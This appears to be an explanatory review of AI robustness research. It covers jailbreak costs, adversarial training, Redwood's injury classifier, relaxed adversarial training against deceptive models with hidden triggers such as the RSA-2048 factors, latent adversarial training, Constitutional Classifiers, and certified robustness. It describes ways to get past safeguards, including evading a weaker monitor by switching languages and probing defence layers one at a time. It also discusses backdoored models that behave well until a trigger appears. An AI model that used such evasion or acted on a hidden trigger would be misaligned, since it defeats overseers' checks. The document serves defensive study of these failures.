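According to AISI, the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer put into them. AISI asked experts to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in each of two leading systems released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is one attack that makes a model comply with a wide range of requests it was trained to refuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the later one, where they had to invent a new attack. AISI attributes progress of this kind, a fortyfold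 improvement in this case, to extra safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It was often much easier to get answers to other kinds of harmful request, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

Greater capability can even help an attacker. If a separate, weaker model monitors the conversation, an attacker can switch to a language or code that the main model understands and the monitor doesn't. A company that upgrades its main model without upgrading the monitor may make this attack easier.

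If effort is what counts, worst-case reliability doesn't come free with capability, although companies have paid for some of it.

### Reliability without an attacker

The other half of the argument is that average-case reliability does rise with capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested this for AI agents and found that it is only partly true. They excluded adversarial attacks and looked at four dimensions of reliability, using twelve measures:

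- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

Accuracy isn't enough because it doesn't measure consistency. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p̂ₜ* of its attempts at task *t*, it scores (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)² for that task. Its outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

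Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds on 60% of its attempts at every task. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.04. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 problems involving web browsing and file handling, and from 26 customer-service tasks in the τ-bench benchmark. The researchers also made tools fail with a probability of 20% and reworded each instruction in five ways.

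Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded an instruction. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they were no better than older ones at predicting which tasks they would fail. Newer models also broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often, and serious violations were rare.

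The consistency scores need careful interpretation, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five is perfectly consistent. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps partly because they failed more reliably. Similarly, a model can look safe in the jailbreak tests because it can't do much. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but they expect harder benchmarks to keep models far from perfect accuracy.

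The fall in rule-breaking is encouraging, but a test of this size provides little evidence about rare disasters. Even if an agent broke no rules in all 130 attempts (26 tasks, five attempts each), and the attempts were independent, the tester could be 95% confident only that its violation rate was below about 2.3%.

### Larger models

The best way to separate capability from a company's efforts is to compare models that differ in size but share a design and training method. Howe and colleagues did this with two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, which they turned into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In the main attack, GCG, the attacker could add ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text.

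Among models without any safety training, larger ones were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. In judging film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But in detecting spam, one model was easier to fool than another about a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer.

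Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust when the attacker put the added text near the end of the message instead of at the very end. No model was reliably protected when the attacker put the text at the beginning.

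These success rates depend on how much the attacker can spend, so Howe and colleagues also asked how much computing an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If the defender spends *D*, the attacker's cost in the spam task grows roughly in proportion to

$$D^{k}, \quad k<1$$

for every size of model they studied. If *k* were one half, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains. However, the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continues, very large models could eventually cost more to attack than to defend. This is the best reason in these experiments to think that capability will help in the long run, but it requires the defender to keep paying for adversarial training.

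Ehghaghi and colleagues compared chat models from the Qwen2.5 family and allowed the attacker ten queries for each harmful request. The last column of the table shows how much more computing power the attacker needed to succeed on half of the requests.

| Attack | Success against 0.5B model | Success against 7B model | Increase in computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 73% | 20 times |
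| Rewording by another language model | 99% | 97% | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 99% | 94% | 2.8 times |

The twentyfold increase in compute for GCG is weak evidence of robustness, because most of it comes from running a bigger model. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and GCG runs the model more than a hundred times at each step. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% does show some resistance. But an attacker can choose the method, and templates that need almost no compute still worked 94% of the time.

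More training can also make a model of the same size easier to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, after successive stages of training. The templates succeeded on 50% of harmful requests after the model had learned to imitate good answers, 67% after training on people's preferences, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last stage is a standard way to improve a model's abilities, but here it came with a large loss of robustness.

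### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and letting it write for longer can improve its answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this also makes a model harder to attack. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini and gave them no adversarial training for the tasks. Across a variety of attacks, more reasoning made the models more robust, and in many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero. There were important exceptions, and the researchers also explored new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

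This is the clearest evidence against the claim that capability barely helps. Companies already pay for longer reasoning because it produces better answers, and here it also improved robustness. It probably helps because a model that reasons for longer can detect that an instruction in a web page didn't come from its user. But the finding only covers increases in the defender's compute. An attacker can respond by using more compute too, and the experiments by Howe and colleagues show that attack success can keep rising as the attacker does so.

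*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports similar gains, particularly against prompt injection and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. It also argues that the benefit depends on attackers not seeing the reasoning, because a longer visible chain gives them more to exploit. Longer visible reasoning could therefore make the output as a whole more dangerous even if the final answer is safer. Suppose each sentence of reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a password. A chain of 100 sentences would then reveal it 9.5% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 sentences would reveal it 63% of the time.

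### What robust training costs

The PGD results in *Safetywashing* fit the 2022 post's claim that adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Theorists have proved that some tasks force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but researchers need experiments to measure how much accuracy is lost in practice.

Language models may lose less accuracy when trained to resist attacks. When Howe and colleagues trained their text classifiers on attacked examples, accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. One reason may be that each round of training also included ordinary examples, so the classifiers kept training on the original task. The attacks were also easier to separate from the content, since a string of odd tokens at the end of an email doesn't change whether it is spam.

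The implications for chatbots are less clear. A spam filter has a right answer for every email, but a chatbot that has learned to resist jailbreaks may start refusing harmless questions, which accuracy on spam doesn't measure. Training against one kind of attack can also leave a model more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training on harmful requests in natural language. The extra training cut the success rate of attacks reworded by another model from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%.

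Some people object to robustness research because it adds to capability. Self-driving cars would be far more common if they were more robust, so making them robust is arguably making them better. The ImageNet-A result supports this view for natural difficulties such as bad weather or unusual stop signs, but there is less support for it in the case of deliberate attacks. The text classifiers sometimes improved at the task they were trained on, but that isn't evidence of greater general ability. If the result carries over to chatbots, adversarial training would raise safety without lowering capability much, and companies would lose one of their stronger arguments for not using it.

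## Making failures harder to find

If models don't become robust just by becoming more capable, developers have to train them for robustness or build safeguards around them. The usual training method is adversarial training, which can make the next failure harder to find, but developers can't learn from it how many failures are left.

### The training loop

For an image classifier, one pass through the loop goes like this:

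1. Take some labelled pictures from the training data.
2. For each picture, search for a small change that makes the classifier as wrong as possible. The usual search calculates which adjustments to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, makes them, trims the change back to the permitted size, and repeats.
3. Adjust the classifier's parameters to lower its loss on the altered pictures.
4. Start again, because the classifier has changed and different alterations may now fool it.

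In the min-max objective for image classifiers, step 2 is the maximum over changes δ and step 3 is the minimum over classifiers *h*. But step 2 rarely finds the true maximum. If it returns a change δ̂, then

$$\ell\big(h(x+\hat\delta),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

and training lowers only the left-hand side. With a weak search, the left side can fall almost to zero while the right side stays high. The developers then see an excellent score for a classifier that a better search would break.

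The loop is harder to run on text. A program can brighten a pixel very slightly, but it has to replace a word outright, so it can't raise the loss through small, gradual changes. Changing the words may also change the correct label. A slightly altered picture of a sloth still shows a sloth, but one new word can turn a harmless sentence into a violent one, so someone has to judge each new example.

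Christiano described the basic problem in 2018. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the *N*th failure. The tenth takes 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. Finding the first *N* takes 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 seconds in total. If computers can share the search perfectly, this gives the following results.

| Who is searching | Failures found |
|---|---|
| One computer for a day | 15 |
| One computer for a year | 23 |
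| A thousand computers for a year | 33 |
| A billion copies of the system in use for a year | 53 |

The last row shows what happens if ordinary use turns up failures as fast as a deliberate search does, which is probably too pessimistic an assumption. In that case, developers who search for a year with a thousand computers remove 33 failures, and the public then discovers 20 more. Christiano concluded that the world is so much more complex than any training procedure that it will expose failures the developers can't find.

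The same arithmetic is also encouraging, because once the developers have removed 33 failures, an attacker with one computer needs 544 years to find the next. That is as much computing as the developers used in total. Real attackers may do better. In the spam-filter experiments by Howe and colleagues, the computing an attacker needed grew more slowly than the computing the defender needed. An attacker can also search differently and find failures in a different order. This happened in Go, where Tseng and colleagues trained defenders that rarely lost to familiar attackers but often lost to new ones.

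### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a task that Christiano had proposed, with no limit on how attackers could change the input. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because contractors could recognise them fairly easily, although nobody could write a program that defined them.

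The system used a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on fan fiction, to generate candidate sentences. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated the probability that each sentence contained an injury and rejected those above a threshold. A failure was a sentence that contained an injury but that the classifier let through.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of them injurious. Contractors then attacked it by writing injurious snippets that it scored as safe, and GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones to produce more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples so far, leaving out enough ordinary snippets to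 keep the total constant. The final classifier's training data included 18,910 adversarial examples.

A filter can become safer by rejecting more, so the researchers looked for the strictest threshold that would hardly affect the quality of the stories. They asked contractors to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, where a score of 50% for the filtered ones would mean no loss of quality. They then chose the lowest threshold that kept the score above 48% with reasonable confidence. The chosen thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the filter rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but the language model could generate another each time, and the filtered sentences scored between 49.2% and 49.6%.

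| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The first two rows come from a test on 100,033 new, unaltered snippets. Ordinary failures were already so rare that Redwood estimated it would cost about $10,000 to find one by labelling random snippets. A contractor with the tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8. Most of that saving came from searching for failures deliberately, since contractors without the tool needed only 20 minutes.

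Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. For contractors without the tool, the time increased by a factor of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The final classifier also resisted most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions, and the snippets that fooled it usually fooled the earlier versions too. This suggests that the training repaired old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

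One doubling is far less than an early critic had hoped for, though. The critic wanted an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person couldn't find a failure. Raising the time needed to find one from 26 minutes to most of a working year would take another 12 doublings. If failures become harder to find in the way Christiano supposed, each doubling would take the developers twice as much effort as the last.

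The result on ordinary inputs is hard to interpret because the strict threshold left too few errors to compare. All four classifiers, including those from the intermediate rounds, missed either two or three injurious snippets. Even if adversarial training had halved the failure rate, the expected result would have been two misses against one, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. One reader suggested that future experiments use a task where wrongly rejecting a harmless output also counts as a serious error, so that researchers couldn't make a weak classifier look excellent just by lowering its threshold. A member of the team agreed that this might have been wise, but noted that the classifiers didn't seem to differ much at higher thresholds either.

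### Redwood's second thoughts

The researchers later wrote that their first announcement had been too positive. They had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. But random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training had neither reduced their frequency nor eliminated the worst ones. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

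The researchers blamed several of their own choices. They had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so the contractors wrote mostly borderline cases, such as a passage that only hinted that someone had been injured the day before. As a result, the training data included few of the blatant failures that mattered most. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples it was given. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets as harmless, though most of them weren't.

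The researchers also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' habits. They updated it only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so a contractor who found a trick that worked could keep using it. A classifier trained on such examples can learn to flag that trick and look more robust without getting better at recognising injuries in general. If this happened, the doubling in attack time overstates the improvement. More frequent retraining would have forced the contractors to find new tricks.

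Another problem was that the filter let injuries through because it didn't understand the sentence, which made its failures benign in Christiano's sense. A larger model would probably have made fewer such mistakes, but this would have taught the researchers little about malign failures. They wanted to move to tasks in which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe. One of their main reasons for optimism was that a model that understands how to do something harmful should also be able to learn not to do it.

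They didn't regard the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work, because their mistakes could explain the weak results. That seems fair, but the experiment is still evidence that a strong team can spend months on a simple task, use human attackers carefully, and produce a filter that one person can break in under an hour.

### Describing a failure without producing it

Some failures can't be found by searching longer. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. It is the product of two primes, which nobody knew when Evan Hubinger wrote *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* in 2019. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two primes. A tester can't trigger the bad behaviour without factoring RSA-2048, but the model can check whether two numbers are the factors by multiplying them. If somebody publishes the factors,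 the model may encounter them in use.

Christiano devised this example for a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training so that it can do something else later. A simpler trigger would be the date, since any model could detect that its input mentions events from after its training.

Christiano's remedy, which Hubinger developed in detail, is to relax the adversary's task. The adversary can supply a description of inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of a specific input that makes the model misbehave. Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. An overseer judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if it would do something unacceptable. This standard is easier to meet because honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable.

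Some descriptions are unfair. No model could pass a test on "inputs that would make it want to kill everyone", because the description assumes the failure. Hubinger suggested weighting each description by how likely it is to apply. The probability of unacceptable behaviour in use is then roughly

$$\max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable}\mid \alpha)$$

where α is a description and *P*(α) is the probability that an input in use will fit it. If one input in a million contains the factors, and the model misbehaves on 90% of those, the product is 0.9 in a million. A description that fits one input in a trillion adds almost nothing, even if the model is certain to misbehave on it. The penalty is therefore closer to a measure of tail risk than to the strict worst case. If an enemy is choosing the inputs, the overseer has to allow for that when estimating *P*(α).

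The overseer can't test the model on an input that nobody can produce, so it has to work out what the model would do by examining its internal workings. Hubinger proposed building the overseer from the model itself, strengthened with extra computing power, tools for inspecting models and human help. A misaligned model might produce a misaligned overseer, so one of his suggestions was to use an older version of the model that the developers still trust. If this overseer finds a problem, the developers can go back through the saved versions to where the problem first appeared and retrain from just before that point.

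A model could also misbehave at random, without any trigger to describe. Suppose it has behaved acceptably in *m* training steps, and that before training every failure rate seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one unacceptable action in *n* steps of use is then

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

If a model completes a million training steps without failing, the chance that it fails at least once in a billion steps of use is 99.9%. If the numbers are reversed, the chance is 0.1%. Few developers can train for a thousand times as many steps as their system will run, and these estimates hold only if the model can't tell training from use.

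### Searching the model's internal states

Nobody has built the overseer that Hubinger described, but researchers have developed a simpler relative of his method. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the numbers inside the model instead of the text it reads. Let *f(x)* be the model's internal state partway through processing a request, and let *g* be the rest of the model, which turns that state into an answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

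$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\;\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, *y* a harmless answer and *ỹ* a harmful one, and the loss 𝓛 is high when the model assigns an answer low probability. The adversary looks for a change δ to the model's internal states, no larger than ε, that makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely. Training then adjusts θ to do the opposite. Because internal states vary continuously, the adversary can use the gradient of the loss to find δ, as it can with pixels.

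Adversarial training on a model's internal states might remove a failure without anyone finding the text that triggers it. A trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048 can only affect the model's behaviour by changing its internal state, and the search for harmful states may reach a similar one by another route. But the search may miss that state, or turn up states that no text could produce. The training also needs examples of the harmful answers, so it works on known kinds of misbehaviour with unknown triggers, whereas Hubinger's overseer was supposed to recognise misbehaviour that nobody had listed.

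A model that resists every attack might become useless for ordinary requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) therefore combines adversarial training with training on harmless requests without the adversary. Keeping the model's answers to those requests close to its original ones helped more capable models retain their abilities.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the method to statements from a personality test, training a model to reject undesirable statements while the adversary pushes it to agree. The paper argues that changes at this level can last longer than changes from training on altered inputs, because the model represents high-level concepts more abstractly there. In the jailbreak study, the adversary took 16 search steps for every four training steps, so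 the search accounted for much of the computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes versions of both the attack and the defence that need less computation, as an alternative to retraining all of a model's parameters.

### Safeguards in deployed systems

AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading system and more than seven hours for a later one. The later system's safeguards made a jailbreak harder to find, but the two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

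AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and they produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Protection still varies widely. Some recent systems from other companies could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. A system with strong protection against biological misuse could be much weaker in other areas, partly because companies build some monitors for a single subject. Even within one subject, some harmful requests worked without a jailbreak.

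Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are particularly hard to protect. Users can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any monitors, and the developer can't repair copies that other people are running. AISI reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

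FAR.AI published newer figures in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It used an automated toolkit to run several hundred thousand prompts against four models, then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

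| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every subject tested, or $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below about $14,000 |

FAR.AI calls this result "not a certificate of safety". The estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an experienced attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The figures for the two strongest models show only that they resisted this toolkit. But the limits of current technology can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold between leading models, and FAR.AI says known defences would fix every weakness it found.

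### Fewer refusals at a lower cost

Strong safeguards sometimes block harmless requests, and they use computing power. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system of separate classifiers that screen requests and answers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the system refused an extra 0.38%, or about 19. It also needed about 23% more computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these drawbacks limited the system's practical use.

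Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, tested an updated version of that system and three replacements. One replacement uses a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Another has two stages: a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The newest replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal state. The probe adds almost no compute because the main model has already computed that state, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

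Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
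| Single classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost has fallen sharply. If the older system in the table cost about as much to run as the one from 2025, the newest adds less than 1% to the cost of running the main model. A company has little commercial reason to reject a safeguard that cheap. But at a billion requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% still means 500,000 refusals, although some will be justified. The refusals also fall unevenly, because the probe was more likely than the classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions.

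The improvement in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four serious vulnerabilities on average, and would turn up one or none by chance about one time in nine. The tests also differed in their questions, rewards and main models. The strongest evidence for the newest system is that nobody got all eight answers in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Paid testers also failed to do this against the two-stage system, but outside experts later succeeded, with substantial effort and automated tools.

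### Layers that fail together

Companies hope that several imperfect safeguards will add up to a very good one. Suppose an attack has to get past a model's refusal training, a classifier and a monitor that watches for suspicious accounts. If each misses one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million will get past all three.

But the failures may have a common cause. Suppose one attack in 200 is an unfamiliar kind that every layer misses, and each layer independently misses about one in 200 of the rest. A single layer still misses about one attack in 100, so testing each layer alone would give the same results as before.

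| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 199 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 |

With three layers, the shared blind spot makes the system 5,000 times worse than the simple multiplication suggests. In general, if a fraction *s* of attacks gets past everything and each of *n* layers misses a fraction *q* of the others, the share that gets through is

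$$s+(1-s)\,q^{\,n}$$

which never falls below *s*, however many layers the company adds. Even a weak connection between failures matters. For two layers that each miss a fraction *p* of attacks, with a correlation of *r* between their misses, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 1% and *r* is only 0.1, this is about 11 times the figure for independent layers.

The layers protect even less against an attacker who can choose the kind of attack. Once someone finds an unfamiliar kind, it works every time, and the average over all attacks no longer matters.

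Developers can reduce the overlap by making layers that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of their probe and two classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The probe's scores correlated less with the better classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the better classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The test used a fixed set of old attacks, so it can't show how the combination would do against someone searching for a weakness that both share.

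If the system reveals which layer blocked each request, an attacker may be able to solve the layers one at a time, like the blocks of yes-or-no choices in the earlier example. A company therefore has good reason to give the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request.

### Whether a higher cost improves the worst case

By the strict definition, AISI's seven-hour system was no more reliable in the worst case than its ten-minute one. Both had an input that defeated them. But it was more reliable if the set of possible inputs includes only those that an attacker can afford to find. Write *S_B* for the inputs that an attacker with budget *B* can find. The quantity that matters is then

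$$\max_{x\in S_B}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim M(x)}\,[\,L(x,o)\,]$$

Given one hour, AISI's experts could defeat the earlier system but probably not the later one. This counts as a gain in worst-case reliability, as long as the time limit is reported with it.

People judge safes in much the same way, by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools. A safe that holds for 30 minutes is useful if the guards arrive in 20. For an AI system, the guards are the people who notice an attack, close the account and repair the weakness. Seven hours of protection don't help much if nobody reads the logs for ten weeks.

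A jailbreak is also easier to share than a way into a safe. If one expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the average is about 25 seconds of work per person. Seven hours is therefore a substantial barrier when each person has to develop an attack alone, but a much smaller one when people can copy it from a website. Rapid repair limits the copying, except with open-weight models.

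Tests also give only an upper limit on the time or money an attacker needs. When AISI's experts succeed after seven hours, they show that the attack takes at most seven hours of expert work, but someone might still be able to do it in one. Ruling that out would require some kind of proof, such as formal verification tries to provide. FAR.AI's $14,000 isn't a lower limit either, because it applies only to attackers who search the way its toolkit does.

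If several models can help with the same crime, an attacker can choose the one that is cheapest to break. A company that raises the cost of breaking its own model from $14,000 to $1 million may therefore not change what the attacker has to spend. AISI makes a more modest case for strong safeguards on the most capable systems. It expects dangerous abilities to become cheaper to develop, so that somebody will eventually offer them without safeguards. Until then, safeguards on the leading models give governments and others time to prepare.

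Making failures harder to find helps least against malign failures that don't need an attacker. If a model will misbehave when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, it doesn't matter how hard the model is to jailbreak, because whoever publishes the factors may trigger the failure without knowing the model exists.

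## Limits on worst-case guarantees

The main objection to research on worst-case reliability is that nobody can guarantee it. This may mean that we can't specify the property a model should have, that we can't compute a proof that a model has it, or that no useful model has it. Faster computers might make a proof feasible, but they won't help if the model lacks the property or if nobody can write down what "harmful" means.

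### Interval bounds

A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated set makes a model violate a stated property. One way to get a certificate is to follow a whole range of inputs through the network at once. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a family of methods that go through a network layer by layer, keeping a set that contains every value a tampered input could produce, and possibly others. The simplest version, interval bounds, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit.

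Take a tiny network with two inputs, *x*₁ = 1.0 and *x*₂ = 0.5, that computes

$$a=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad b=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=a-b$$

and accepts the input if the score *s* is above 0. Here *a* is 1.5, *b* is 0.5 and the score is 1.0. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, *a* must lie between 1.3 and 1.7 and *b* between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, which proves that no permitted change can get the input rejected.

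| Largest change to each input | Range of *a* | Range of *b* | Lowest score by interval bounds | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 0 to 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the method fails to certify the network even though no permitted change defeats the network. This happens because the bound combines the lowest *a* with the highest *b*, and no single input produces both. This slack can build up from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a deep network that is robust.

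Exact methods avoid the slack by using a solver to find out whether a harmful change exists. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had made these methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the values the units compute), and that networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the size problem by changing the classifier. It turns any image classifier *f* into a smoothed classifier, which makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and runs *f* on each copy. The smoothed classifier then gives the most common answer.

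Suppose *f* gives the top answer with a probability of at least *p_A* and every other answer with a probability of at most *p_B*. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer can't change as long as the attacker's change to the picture is shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*p_B*) is −1.28, so *R* is 0.64. If *f* errs on one noisy copy in a thousand instead of one in ten, *R* rises only to 1.55.

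The proof, for two classes, considers the worst *f* that fits what we know. That classifier puts all its errors on the side towards which the attacker is moving the picture, behind a flat boundary. A change of length *d* brings the picture *d*/σ standard deviations closer to this boundary, so the probability of the right answer falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. The argument assumes nothing about how *f* works, so *f* can be a network of any size. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about *f*.

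Nobody can calculate *p_A* exactly for a neural network, so the user has to estimate it from samples, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that *p_A* is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6 when σ is 0.5.

Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and would provably still label correctly after any change up to the given length.

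| Length of change | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The change that made a classifier mistake a sloth for a race car was at most 0.0078, or about 2 steps, in each pixel. Such a change can have a length of about 3 in a picture of the standard size, which is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. So smoothing could certify only about one picture in eight against a change that no viewer would notice.

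### From pictures to language models

Researchers have kept improving tools for verifying neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest in which eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. But researchers cannot yet verify language models. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), solvers and abstract interpretation, a broad class of methods that includes interval bounds, still work only on small networks. Most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantees. The same work predicts that researchers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

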